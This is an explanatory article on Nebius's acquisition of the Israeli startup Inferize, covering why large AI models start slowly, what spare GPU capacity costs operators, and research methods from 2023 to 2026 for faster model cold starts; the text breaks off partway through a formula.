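# Nebius's purchase of the Israeli inference startup Inferize

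## The purchase in brief and the terms it rests on

On 1 October 2026 the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius announced that it had bought Inferize, a Tel Aviv startup about ten months old with 17 employees and no product on sale. Nebius did not disclose the price, but *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize* (Globes, 2026) cites unnamed sources for a figure between $100 million and $130 million. Inferize works on shortening the time a large AI model takes to start, because the expensive processors assigned to a model do no useful work until it is running.

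### How a model answers a request

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Both training and inference happen mostly on GPUs, processors that do many simple calculations at once and have their own fast memory. The weights must be loaded into that memory before the model can answer requests.

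Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how Kimi K2.6 would run on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, and Kimi K2.6 is an open model, meaning anyone can download its weights. The model has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. Each GPU in the rack has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least three to hold the model. In practice it takes more, since the memory also has to hold data for every conversation in progress.

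When a user sends a question, software first splits the text into tokens, which are often a word or part of one. The GPUs process all the question's tokens together and store the intermediate results in the KV cache, so that they do not have to reprocess the text for each new token of the answer. For a question of 8,000 tokens to Kimi K2.6, this cache takes up roughly 280 megabytes. The GPUs then generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must read the 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes the whole rack a little under a millisecond at its top speed.

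A single reading of the weights can serve many users, though. An inference engine, the software that runs the model on the GPUs (vLLM and SGLang are two common ones), processes requests from different users as a batch. In Epoch AI's formula for questions of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a batch takes 869 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for each user, up to about 870 users. A batch of 87 users would therefore take 0.91 seconds and a batch of 870 would take 1.3 seconds, producing ten times the output in less than 50% more time. These are ideal figures, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the rack's output by more than a third after comparing it with real benchmark runs. Still, providers want their GPUs full because a rack with a handful of users costs about the same as a crowded one and produces a small fraction of the tokens, the unit in which providers usually price inference.

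### A chatbot's day

A retailer's customer-service chatbot might be busy by day and quiet at night. The round numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. One running copy of the model, called a replica, occupies eight GPUs and can handle 200 conversations at once. The chatbot has 1,600 simultaneous conversations for ten hours of the day, 800 for six hours in the early morning and late evening, and 200 for the eight hours of the night. The retailer therefore needs eight, four and one replicas in those periods, or 112 replica-hours a day.

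The simplest arrangement is to keep eight replicas running around the clock. Utilisation, the share of paid-for GPU time that goes to useful work, is then 58% (112 of 192 replica-hours a day). It would be lower if measured in tokens instead of hours, because a running replica is rarely at full capacity.

The obvious remedy is autoscaling, software that adds replicas as the load rises and removes them as it falls. If a replica could start instantly, the retailer would pay for 112 replica-hours and waste none. But each new replica has a cold start, the period between being assigned GPUs and producing its first answer. The GPUs sit idle during this period, mainly because the model's weights are still loading into memory. Globes notes that the same thing happens when an operator updates a model already in service.

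Suppose a cold start takes ten minutes and a discount code starts circulating at noon. Within two minutes the chatbot has a quarter more customers than its eight replicas can handle. The autoscaling software immediately requests two more replicas, and for the next ten minutes customers wait in a queue or get an error.

How much this matters depends on what the retailer, or whoever runs the model for it, has promised. A service-level target is a promised limit on delay or downtime: the first words of an answer within two seconds in 99 cases out of 100, for example. Nebius promises 99.9% uptime on part of its inference service, which leaves about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Four ten-minute failures would use up nearly all of it. (Whether a long queue counts as downtime is a matter for the contract.)

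So the retailer keeps two extra replicas running at all hours, with the model already in memory, in case customers arrive faster than new replicas can start. This spare capacity adds 48 replica-hours a day and lowers utilisation from the ideal 100% to 70%. The cold starts use much less. Going from one replica at night to eight at midday takes seven starts of ten minutes each, or just over one replica-hour. The ratio of about forty to one would be different for another chatbot, but the precaution against slow starts can clearly use far more GPU time than the starts do. Guy Bortnikov, Inferize's chief executive, makes the same point about customers' spending when he says "Keeping spare GPUs running is the price of being ready for demand" in *Nebius acquires 10-month-old stealth AI startup Inferize in $100-150 million deal* (Orbach, 2026).

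### Why an idle GPU is expensive

An idle GPU is still expensive, because most of the cost lies in owning it, and the owner bears that cost whether or not requests arrive. The consulting firm Deloitte puts the price of the most advanced AI chips at $30,000 or more each, and expected chips to make up over half of the $400–450 billion that the world would spend on AI data centres in 2026. Spread over five years of continuous operation, $30,000 comes to 68 cents an hour, before the cost of the building, network and staff.

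An idle GPU saves mainly electricity, which is a small expense compared with rent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a server with Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, draws about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, and an H100 rented for a year cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity at full load costs 13 cents an hour, about 6% of the rent. The saving is smaller than that because an idle GPU still draws some power, and a customer who rents by the hour saves nothing.

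### Who pays for the idle time

Nebius is a neocloud, a company that fills data centres with GPUs and sells access to them to customers who train or run AI models. *AI云新贵”Nebius CEO：“四层架构”对抗巨头*, by the Chinese journalist 张, summarises a June 2026 interview in which Roman Chernin, one of Nebius's founders, sorted its products by their unit of sale. Giants such as Microsoft and Meta buy capacity by the megawatt, and Chernin estimates that there are only a few dozen such customers in the world. Research teams, which number in the hundreds or thousands, rent by the GPU-hour. Companies that build products on top of models and would rather not deal with GPUs buy tokens through Token Factory, Nebius's managed inference service.

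A customer that rents GPUs installs its own inference engine, handles its own autoscaling and pays Nebius for every hour it holds the machines, whether they are busy or idle. At $2 per GPU-hour, the retailer running eight replicas around the clock would pay $3,072 a day, including $1,280 for idle GPU time.

An endpoint is the network address to which a customer's software sends its requests, and a dedicated endpoint has replicas that serve only that customer. The provider runs the engine and the autoscaling, but it commonly charges for the time that replicas are running, so a customer who wants two spare replicas still pays for them. At the same rate, the retailer's 160 replica-hours would cost $2,560. The provider can also be left with idle GPUs, because it must have enough available for the endpoint to scale up at midday and find other work for them at night.

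Nebius (2025) launched Token Factory with dedicated endpoints that offered autoscaling and a 99.9% uptime promise. It did not state in the announcement who pays while a replica is starting or idle. One large customer, the e-commerce group Prosus, described using such endpoints for up to 200 billion tokens a day, an average of 2.3 million a second.

When customers pay per token, the provider bears the cost of idle time. Many customers share the same replicas and pay only for their input and output tokens, so a quiet night costs the retailer nothing. The provider has to recover the cost of unused hours through the token price or accept a thinner margin. It has one advantage over the retailer because its customers are not all busy at once. A chatbot in Berlin may have little traffic while one in San Francisco is at its peak. But customers can share a replica only if they use the same model,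 and Chernin said Token Factory had about 60 open models. For a model that few people use, the provider must either keep a replica running for occasional requests or make the first user after a pause wait through a cold start.

The value to Nebius of the same improvement in starting time therefore depends on what it is selling. When it sells tokens, it can save money on spare GPUs it no longer needs to hold back, or sell them to someone else. If it rents out GPUs instead, most of the benefit would go to the customer, and Nebius would gain only if it could charge for the faster starts or use them to win business.

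### How much computing goes to inference

The potential gain from the purchase also depends on how much of the world's AI computing is inference. Deloitte estimates that share at a third in 2023, half in 2025 and roughly two-thirds in 2026. The 2026 figure is a forecast made before the year began. Deloitte's source for the series is a January 2025 essay by Rodrigo Liang, a co-founder of SambaNova, which makes inference chips. The estimates may still be right, but the essay is weak evidence for figures about the whole industry.

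Figures for individual companies partly support Deloitte's figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, which fits Deloitte's half. Research and development had taken the larger share the year before. Anthropic fits less well, since most of its 2025 spending on computing went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's documentation for the same data. CoreWeave, an American neocloud that rents out GPUs, has confirmed that more than half of its fleet now serves inference, according to *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) by the investment firm Activant Capital. The shift toward inference therefore seems well established, but the exact two-thirds share much less so.

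Nebius makes its own case for the shift to inference in *The AI cloud will be won at the software layer*, arguing that training creates a model, whereas inference grows with every user and request once the model is part of a product. Yet its customers had come to it mainly for training, according to LeMagIT's *Data centers, entraînement, inférence, agents IA* (2026), published four weeks after the Inferize announcement. The industry-wide inference share of two-thirds should therefore not be assumed to hold in Nebius's own data centres.

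Growth in demand may matter more than the share. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. Supply growth may also have sped up since. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, still well short of tenfold. If the shortage is real, a provider that holds a GPU in reserve loses the revenue from tokens it could have sold, on top of the cost of owning the GPU.

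## Why a large model starts slowly and how much spare capacity that requires

The retailer's chatbot had a cold start of ten minutes, which is realistic for a large model. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports start times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights), 160 seconds for models with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. Those timings began with the GPUs and software already in place. *Booting Fast and Slow* (Sinitambirivoutin, Goubet and Manevich, 2026) reports that the largest models at H Company, which builds AI agents, took up to 27 minutes from the request for a new replica.

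The stages of a cold start add up to a simple formula:

start time = machine + image + (size of weights ÷ bandwidth) + engine set-up

"Machine" is the time to get a server with GPUs, and "image" is the time to download the software onto it. Bandwidth is how fast data moves from storage into GPU memory, in gigabytes per second. Engine set-up covers everything else before the first answer.

### Getting a machine and its software

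A company that rents GPUs by the hour may have none when it needs to start a model, and must then wait for a server. Shekhar (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer in May that adding a server with A100 GPUs, Nvidia's 2020 generation, to a cluster on Microsoft's cloud normally takes five to ten minutes. Some users had waited 10 or 11 minutes. Part of that time is spent installing drivers, the software through which the operating system controls the GPUs. Red Hat, which sells software for running such clusters, found that supplying precompiled drivers saves two and a half to three minutes. *Fast scaling*, a handbook from the inference software company Modular, puts the wait across clouds at 30 seconds to several minutes, or hours for GPUs in short supply.

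A provider that already has empty servers in its cluster skips this stage, but those servers are also spare capacity, even though they have no model in memory.

The server then downloads a container image, a package holding the inference engine and the libraries it needs. *Dissecting LLM Container Cold-Start*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as robcronin (2026), reports a test on an A100 with a 14-gigabyte image containing vLLM and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Downloading and unpacking the image took 141 seconds, and vLLM then took another 176 seconds to start.

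H Company's engineers measured a similar delay of two and a half minutes, whatever the size of the model. That was less than a tenth of the startup time for a model with 397 billion parameters and 18% for one with 27 billion. The delay occurs only on a server that has never run that version of the software, but such servers are common in a cluster that changes often. H Company had nine versions spread over 116 servers, and one of the newest was on 4% of them.

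### Moving the weights

The weights are usually stored in a remote storage service or on the server's own disk. The engine reads them into the server's ordinary memory, then copies them into GPU memory. In principle, the loading time is the size of the weights divided by the hardware's bandwidth, but the engine often achieves only a small fraction of that bandwidth.

H Company's 397-billion-parameter model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, takes up 409 gigabytes. In a benchmark, loading it from Amazon's storage service onto an eight-GPU server took 593 seconds, or 0.69 gigabytes per second. The engineers had calculated that the network could carry 12.5 gigabytes per second. One cause of the slow load was a copy command that used a single connection, which Amazon limits to 0.625 gigabytes per second. When they dropped that command and let the engine read from storage directly, the load took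 longer, 892 seconds. Each GPU needs only an eighth of the weights, but the software for each one was downloading the whole model and discarding the rest, so the server downloaded 3.2 terabytes in total.

Loading a model from a local disk can also be slow. The engineering post *Cloudburst*, last revised in August 2026, describes loading the 117 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B onto one of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. The disk could read 7 to 8 gigabytes per second, so the load should have taken about 15 seconds, but it took 531. A repeat test gave the same result. This was an extreme case because every cache had been emptied beforehand, which normally happens only when the server restarts. With the weights still in the server's memory from an earlier run, the same load took 31 seconds.

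NVIDIA got closer to the hardware's limits with its own loader. It loaded a 15-gigabyte model from three kinds of Amazon storage in 14.3, 7.5 and 4.9 seconds, or 1.0 to 3.1 gigabytes per second.

Copying from ordinary memory to GPU memory is much faster than reading from storage. The link to the B200 has a theoretical speed of 64 gigabytes per second, at which 117 gigabytes would take 1.8 seconds. *Cloudburst* reports reaching 38 gigabytes per second after a good deal of tuning, for a copy time of 3.1 seconds. Standard software is slower. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) found that vLLM needed nearly five seconds to load a 16-billion-parameter model from memory onto an H100. At two bytes per parameter, that is between 6 and 7 gigabytes per second.

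### Preparing the engine

Kabakibo and colleagues split vLLM's start-up into six steps and timed each one on 22 small and medium-sized models. For Llama 3.2 3B on an H100, the six steps took 20.3 seconds. vLLM first imports its libraries and starts its processes. It then loads the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in less than 0.3 seconds. Next, it loads the weights and compiles the model's code. It then does a trial run to measure how much GPU memory is left for the KV cache, and finally records the commands it will send to the GPU.

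Most of this work is a series of small jobs on the server's CPU, and very little of it runs in parallel. At any moment at least one CPU core was running at full load, but rarely more than two. The GPU is therefore idle for much of the start, and replacing the H100 GPU with the much less powerful L40S made almost no difference to most of the steps.

Start-up time also varies with the software. For the same model, it varied more than fourfold across nine major vLLM releases over a year and a half. Larger models don't always take longer on the basic steps. Yuan and colleagues measured 26 seconds for importing libraries and starting processes with Qwen3-30B, and importing libraries took 21 seconds in the *Cloudburst* test of a model four times the size.

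Compilation translates the model's Python code into instructions suited to the particular GPU, and vLLM saves the results on disk. Kabakibo and colleagues found that compilation took 3 to 6 seconds with saved results and 11 to 21 seconds without. It can take far longer for models with 8-bit weights, whose calculations rely on specially compiled code. At H Company, a 235-billion-parameter model of this kind started in 4 minutes 53 seconds with saved results and 14 minutes 56 seconds without. A new server has no saved results unless the operator copies them there, so a replica added during a rush may well have the slower start.

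Generating a single token involves a long series of small GPU programs. If the CPU launched each one separately, the GPU would keep pausing between them. In the recording step, the engine therefore does a practice run and saves the whole series as a CUDA graph, which it can later launch with one command. It needs a separate graph for each batch size it expects to serve. With Llama 2 7B, Kabakibo and colleagues measured recording times of 0.33 seconds for three batch sizes and 1.8 seconds for 60.

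*Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that recorded graphs for 512 batch sizes, which it describes as typical of real services. On eight H200 GPUs, Qwen3-235B took 650 seconds to get ready at 16 bits, not counting the time to load weights or start processes. Without graphs it took 62 seconds, so recording accounted for about nine-tenths of the time. With 8-bit weights the total fell to between 136 and 146 seconds because the practice runs were faster. An operator can skip the recording, but the model then generates tokens noticeably more slowly for as long as the replica runs.

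Once the engine is ready, the first request takes little time. In robcronin's test, vLLM took 0.16 seconds to give its first answer, and Yuan and colleagues report 0.08 to 0.81 seconds to the first token for a 1,000-token question. Other steps can add delay. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports that routing the request, getting the server ready and producing the first token together took 3.6 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B, out of a start already cut to 16 seconds.

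A server can also report that it is ready before it has loaded the model. llama.cpp, a lightweight engine that robcronin tested alongside vLLM, reported that it was ready within about five seconds but did not load the weights until a request came in, so the first user would have waited another 45 seconds.

### Which stage dominates

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits has 140 gigabytes of weights, and one with a trillion parameters at 8 bits has 1,000 gigabytes. Dividing by the bandwidth gives the loading times:

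| Bandwidth achieved | 70 billion parameters, 16 bits (140 GB) | 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits (1,000 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 140 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 7 GB/s | 20 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 50 GB/s | 3 seconds | 20 seconds |

The lowest speed is somewhat higher than that of H Company's original set-up. A good solid-state disk can reach 7 gigabytes per second, and the shared storage in one of the clusters that Yuan and colleagues used was rated at 50 gigabytes per second.

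*Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, breaks down the startup time of Ling-2.6-1T, an 8-bit model with a trillion parameters, on a server with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. The start took 527 seconds. Reading and preparing the weights took 495 of those seconds, at just under 2 gigabytes per second. The other 32 seconds, which faster loading would not remove, included 13 for the tokenizer, about 8 for recording CUDA graphs and 5 for connecting the GPUs to one another.

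If engine set-up takes those 32 seconds, loading accounts for 97% of the start time at 1 gigabyte per second and 38% at 50 gigabytes per second, excluding the time for the machine and the image. Loading and engine set-up take equal time at about 31 gigabytes per second, and above that speed set-up takes longer than loading.

The true crossover is probably much lower, because LMSYS recorded graphs for only three batch sizes. Liu and colleagues needed about 140 seconds to prepare an 8-bit model a quarter the size of Ling-2.6-1T with 512 graphs. If Ling-2.6-1T took the same time, engine set-up would take longer than loading once the loading speed exceeded 7 gigabytes per second, which a single good disk can reach. Speeding up only the loading would therefore soon bring little further gain, which is why the methods developed since 2023 deal with different stages.

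Getting a server and its software image can take longer than loading the weights and setting up the engine. The server takes five to ten minutes and the software another two and a half, a total of 7.5 to 12.5 minutes, so Ling-2.6-1T would take at least eight minutes to start even if its weights loaded instantly. Faster loading and engine set-up help most when an operator already has GPUs with the software installed and wants to switch models.

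### Spare replicas for a steady rise

The start time determines how far demand can grow before help arrives. Suppose demand rises by 10 requests per second every minute, and one replica can handle 5 requests per second. The service then needs two more replicas each minute. If a start takes ten minutes, a replica ordered now will give its first answer when demand is 100 requests per second higher. Twenty replicas have to be running already to handle those 100 requests:

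spare replicas = growth rate × start time ÷ capacity of one replica

The ten-minute start requires 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20 spare replicas, while a 30-second (0.5-minute) start requires 10 × 0.5 ÷ 5 = 1. At eight GPUs per replica, the operator needs 160 spare GPUs for the ten-minute start and eight for the 30-second start.

Before traffic rises, the 20 spare replicas are loaded and idle. As it rises, they gradually fill with requests while the autoscaling software starts two new replicas a minute. After ten minutes, all 20 spares are busy and another 20 replicas are at various stages of their cold starts. H Company's engineers say slow starts had forced them to keep GPUs running "just in case".

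The start time in the formula must be measured from the moment demand changes, so it includes the time the autoscaling software takes to detect the change. If detection takes a minute, the 30-second start becomes 90 seconds and requires three spare replicas instead of one. The ten-minute start becomes 11 minutes and requires 22 instead of 20. A provider with very fast starts therefore has proportionally more to gain from quicker detection.

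Start times also vary. Yuan and colleagues launched up to eight copies of a model on one server and found that the starts slowed one another down, mainly because their processes competed for storage and memory while importing libraries. Three of robcronin's 12 vLLM runs crashed for unrelated reasons. An operator with strict service-level targets would have to plan for slow or failed starts by keeping more replicas than the formula gives for a typical start.

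But an operator can foresee some of the growth. If the retailer's customers arrive at nine every morning and replicas take ten minutes to start, the software can start them at ten to nine. They occupy GPUs while they start, but they don't have to run overnight. The operator still needs spare replicas for growth that the forecast misses.

### Sudden jumps

The formula fails when demand leaps instead of climbing. If 100 additional requests per second arrive all at once, the service immediately needs 20 more replicas. It makes no difference whether a new one would take ten minutes or 30 seconds, because either way the customers are already there. Adding the jump to the formula gives:

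spare replicas = (sudden jump + growth rate × start time) ÷ capacity of one replica

Faster starts reduce only the part of the spare capacity that depends on traffic growth, but they also limit the queue that builds when spare replicas run out. With no spare capacity, a jump of 100 requests per second leaves 3,000 requests waiting if new replicas start in 30 seconds, and 60,000 if they take ten minutes. The 20 new replicas would then only keep pace with new arrivals, so clearing the queue would require more replicas. Ten more could clear 3,000 requests in a minute, but would need 20 minutes to clear 60,000.

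A 30-second wait for a new replica would exceed a two-second target like the chatbot's, but it may be fine for a program that summarises documents overnight.

### Bursts in real demand

Companies sometimes publish traces, which are logs of when requests reached their models and how long each one was. Researchers commonly measure how unevenly the requests arrive with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. If requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, the value is 1. A higher value means they arrive in bunches.

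BurstGPT, one of the early public traces, covers 5.29 million requests to two models over four months. *FineServe* (2026), which introduces a newer trace from a marketplace for many models, describes BurstGPT's traffic as having pronounced bursts and a pattern that keeps changing.

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on far more data, covering 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud. Demand peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. Requests also often came in bursts within a 20-minute window, but this varied by model and by day. The largest general-purpose model had bursts throughout Monday and Tuesday and steady traffic on Thursday and Friday, while a role-playing model had no bursts all day. Xiang and colleagues suspect the difference depends partly on who sends the requests, since people type one message at a time while programs can submit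 hundreds together.

A few customers can shift total traffic. Of the 2,412 customers who used Alibaba's cheapest general-purpose model in that study, 29 sent 90% of the requests. If one of them starts a large job, traffic jumps suddenly in a way no daily forecast would predict. Traffic to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was much steadier, with a coefficient close to 1. That model had more customers, and the ten largest sent only half the requests.

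Microsoft's Azure traces, with one set of conversations and one of coding requests, are another common source, but they may be a poor guide to current demand. *TraceLab* (2026) finds that the coding requests resemble autocompletion more than the work of today's coding agents, which call a model repeatedly as they run tools and read the results. It also finds that most published traces lack this pattern of repeated calls.

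Kabakibo and colleagues found that peak demand was 2 to 20 times the average in several public traces, including ones from Azure and Alibaba. A fleet large enough for the peak would have an average utilisation of 50% at a ratio of 2 and 5% at a ratio of 20. The upper end is somewhat doubtful, because the paper they cite for the Azure trace is from 2017, before companies sold access to large language models. At least part of the range may describe other kinds of computing.

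*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record, covering 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on one inference platform in the year to April 2026. Requests to most models came in bursts, and popular models were not necessarily steadier than obscure ones. Busy and quiet periods also tended to last, which strengthens the case for fast starts, because a replica that becomes ready one minute into a busy period will probably still be needed.

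Nixon and colleagues also found that requests are a poor unit for planning capacity. Over two months, the number of replicas running one DeepSeek model fell with the number of tokens, while the number of requests stayed roughly level. The spare-capacity formula also works with tokens per second in place of requests. An operator using tokens would see load grow when customers begin sending longer documents, even if the number of requests stayed the same.

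A provider with many models also has to handle changes in which ones are in use. *Prism* (2025) examined four traces from several services, counting a model as active if it had received a request in the past two minutes. In the most stable trace, from the inference provider Novita AI, the set of active models changed 54 times an hour on average. Suppose a provider keeps one spare replica of each of its 60 models. If no more than ten models ever surge at the same time, ten empty sets of GPUs would be enough, because each could run whichever model needed it. But this works only if the model can start within the delay that customers accept. Otherwise, the provider has to decide in advance which model each spare GPU will run.

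None of these statistics gives the growth rate in the formula. The coefficient of variation describes gaps between individual requests, which last a fraction of a second on a busy service. An inference engine can absorb bunched requests by making its batches larger. The spare capacity required depends on how far demand can climb while a replica starts, which could differ widely between two services with the same coefficient. The trace that Nixon and colleagues published records the time of every request, so a provider could use it to calculate each model's largest rise in demand over any ten minutes, or any 30 seconds.

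### How busy inference GPUs are

*Valve* (2026), a paper on sharing GPUs between urgent and non-urgent requests, reports that average utilisation in production is low and attributes this to the spare capacity that operators keep for bursts. robcronin estimates that keeping replicas running around the clock can double or triple spending on GPUs, which would reduce utilisation to between a third and a half of what the operator could otherwise achieve. The post does not include measurements to support the estimate.

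*Harvest* (2026) cites a two-week study of a large cloud provider, in which GPUs in an inference-only cluster had 43% of their memory occupied on average, with a median of 29%. These figures don't show how much of the time the GPUs were idle. vLLM reserves the available GPU memory for its KV cache at startup, before any customer has sent a request, so a spare replica with nothing to do would appear almost full.

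Common measures of computing activity have the opposite problem. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university cluster, reports that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool can show 100% utilisation for an A100 when a program is using one of its 108 processing units. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) criticises a more detailed measure on Nvidia's H100 generation on similar grounds. A GPU can look busy while doing little useful work, and a low reading can have many causes, such as waiting for data from memory.

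Even a truly idle GPU may not be spare capacity. *Herschel* (2026) describes a service running the model GLM-5.2 on four accelerators from a maker other than Nvidia. In a 25-second sample, the accelerators were idle for 13.8 seconds. The replica was already running, but its processes were waiting for the inference engine to send the next commands, so faster cold starts would not recover that time.

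## 2023 to 2026: methods for starting large models faster

In 2023, companies that offered models on demand had two main ways to avoid slow starts. Some kept spare replicas running, as Amazon did in its serverless inference service, where customers pay for use and the provider manages the machines. Others kept model weights in their servers' main memory, which the CPU uses. Both worked well for the small models of earlier years. *ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) explained that neither suited large language models, because spare GPUs cost too much and a few models of hundreds of gigabytes each would fill the main memory.

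### Faster files and local copies

The ServerlessLLM team, most of them at the University of Edinburgh, noticed that GPU servers had much unused storage. An eight-GPU server can have up to 4 terabytes of main memory and 64 terabytes of fast solid-state disk. ServerlessLLM keeps models in this storage, so new replicas need to download their weights less often.

Reading from a local disk was slow too, though. Loading Llama 2 70B onto eight GPUs took 84 seconds with PyTorch, the standard library for building models. A model consists of many separate arrays of numbers, called tensors, and about a third of them are smaller than a megabyte. PyTorch read them one at a time into main memory and then copied them to the GPU. ServerlessLLM converts each model in advance into continuous files, grouped by the GPU they are meant for, with an index of where each tensor begins. A start then goes as follows:

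1. Several threads read the file from disk in 16-megabyte chunks, bypassing the operating system's cache.
2. Each chunk arrives in a part of main memory that the GPU can read directly, which saves a copy.
3. The chunk moves on to the GPU while later chunks are still coming off the disk.
4. Meanwhile, the inference engine sets itself up and uses the index to work out where each tensor will be.

As Fu and colleagues added the improvements one at a time, loading speed rose by a factor of 1.2 with large chunks, 2.1 with bypassing the cache, 2.3 with extra threads, 1.4 with directly readable memory and 1.5 with overlapping the steps. Together, the improvements made loading about 12 times as fast as in their simplest version. The gain over existing loaders was smaller. On a server with eight A5000 GPUs and disks that could read 12 gigabytes per second, ServerlessLLM loaded Llama 2 70B 8.2 times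 as fast as PyTorch and 4.7 times as fast as Safetensors, a newer file format.

A cluster also has to choose which server should start the model. ServerlessLLM estimates each server's startup time by adding the wait for earlier loads to the time needed to load the weights, which is their size divided by the bandwidth from where they are stored. If the best server is busy with another model, the software can move the conversation in progress to a different server. It sends only the tokens, which take up tens or hundreds of kilobytes, and the new server recomputes the KV cache, which would take gigabytes to send.

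In a test on four servers with 16 A40 GPUs, ServerlessLLM started a model with 6.7 billion parameters in 0.8 seconds on average. Ray Serve, a widely used serving system, took 12.1 seconds, or 8.2 with a disk cache added. For a 30-billion-parameter model, ServerlessLLM averaged 7.5 seconds and Ray Serve 213. Much of that gap must be queueing, because the test network could download the model's 66 gigabytes in under a minute. When conversations were longer, ServerlessLLM's average for this model rose to 90 seconds because all the GPUs were busy, and faster loading could not free them.

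### Copying weights from running replicas

A local cache helps only if the server already holds the model it needs. A burst of demand may need a model on many servers at once, and most of them will not have it. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replayed the BurstGPT trace with ServerlessLLM's caching rules and found the model missing from main memory in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the time. *λScale* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated servers with room in memory for three of 12 models and found that a model was pushed out within 15 seconds more than 95% of the time.

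Both teams used the network that connects GPUs in different servers. It carries 100 to 400 gigabits (12.5 to 50 gigabytes) per second, while the disks that Zhang and colleagues considered delivered at most 1.25 gigabytes per second to each GPU. Even at peak load, in a set-up that used the network heavily, more than 40% of its capacity was free.

BlitzScale keeps a list of where each model's weights are. When demand rises, it copies the weights from a running replica to a new one, which forwards them to the next while still receiving them. Starting many replicas therefore takes little longer than starting one. If no replica is running, BlitzScale can load the weights from a single copy in the main memory of any server in the cluster.

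Even this network was too slow for the strictest targets. Qwen2.5-72B has 144 gigabytes of weights, or 36 gigabytes for each of four GPUs. At 25 gigabytes per second, copying each GPU's share takes 1.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues calculated that new replicas had to be ready within half a second for every request in the trace to get its first token within 1.25 seconds.

BlitzScale therefore starts using a new replica before all its weights have arrived. A model computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Once the first few layers have arrived, the new replica runs them for waiting requests, and the overloaded replica runs the rest. The new replica runs more of the layers as they arrive. According to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), *PISeL* (2024) had already overlapped downloading, copying and computing within a single replica, which gave a 63% speed-up for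 PyTorch on GPUs.

On real traces, with models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, BlitzScale shortened the time to the first token by 47% to 75% compared with ServerlessLLM. For a single model, it used 49% less GPU time than a fleet sized for peak demand, without missing any service-level targets. However, the method does not address engine set-up. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own serving platform in Rust and C++ to keep set-up short, so an operator who adopted only the weight transfer would still have to wait for vLLM to set up. Copying weights can also slow the replicas already serving customers. Poorly chosen routes made loading take 1.5 times as long and increased the longest delays between tokens by 50%.

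λScale cuts a model into blocks and has every server pass on the blocks it has received. Sending *k* blocks around a group of *n* servers, including the source, takes *k* − 1 + log₂ *n* steps. With 16 blocks, one new server needs 16 steps and seven new servers need 18. Servers that hold the whole model between them can form a temporary replica, and each begins working alone once it has every block. Yu and colleagues put Llama 13B, about 26 gigabytes, on eight servers in under a second. On a real trace, λScale cut the delay that the slowest tenth of requests exceeded by a factor of 2.4 to 5, at 18% to 31% lower cost than the systems they compared it with.

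When no server nearby has the weights, a server must download them from remote storage, and its connection limits the speed. *HydraServe* (2025) divides the model among several servers. At 2 gigabytes per second, one server would need 70 seconds to download 140 gigabytes, but four servers could each download a quarter in 17.5 seconds. The servers answer the first requests together, passing intermediate results from one to the next, and later merge into ordinary replicas. With four servers loading in parallel, cold starts on V100 and A10 GPUs were up to 4.7 times as fast as with vLLM and up to 3.1 times as fast as with ServerlessLLM. The method requires several servers to have free GPUs at the same moment, and until they merge, generating each token requires sending data over the network between them.

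Operators also reload models when they regroup their GPUs, for example to replace four two-GPU replicas with two four-GPU replicas. *OServe* (2026) avoids that reload, which takes minutes, by moving the weights directly between GPUs. Short requests finish on the old arrangement, while long ones move to the new one with their KV caches. OServe plans the transfers with a quick heuristic, so the plan is not always optimal.

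### Several models on the same GPUs

Faster copying is most useful for popular models, while rarely used models may not need GPUs of their own. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 779 models on Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace. The least popular 94.1% received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs, or some 5,300. Each of those GPUs handled fewer than 0.2 requests per second, when a well-used GPU could handle several. *C2CServe* (2026) found a similar pattern in a three-week Alibaba trace of 89 models, where the median active model was idle in 96% of hours.

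One solution is to keep several models in a GPU's memory at once, but Alibaba's models averaged 25 gigabytes, so only two or three fit. Another is to load a model when a request arrives and remove it when the answer is finished. Xiang and colleagues showed why this also saves less than it seems to. If each of *M* models receives requests independently at an average rate λ, and an answer takes *T* seconds, the expected number of models in use at any moment is:

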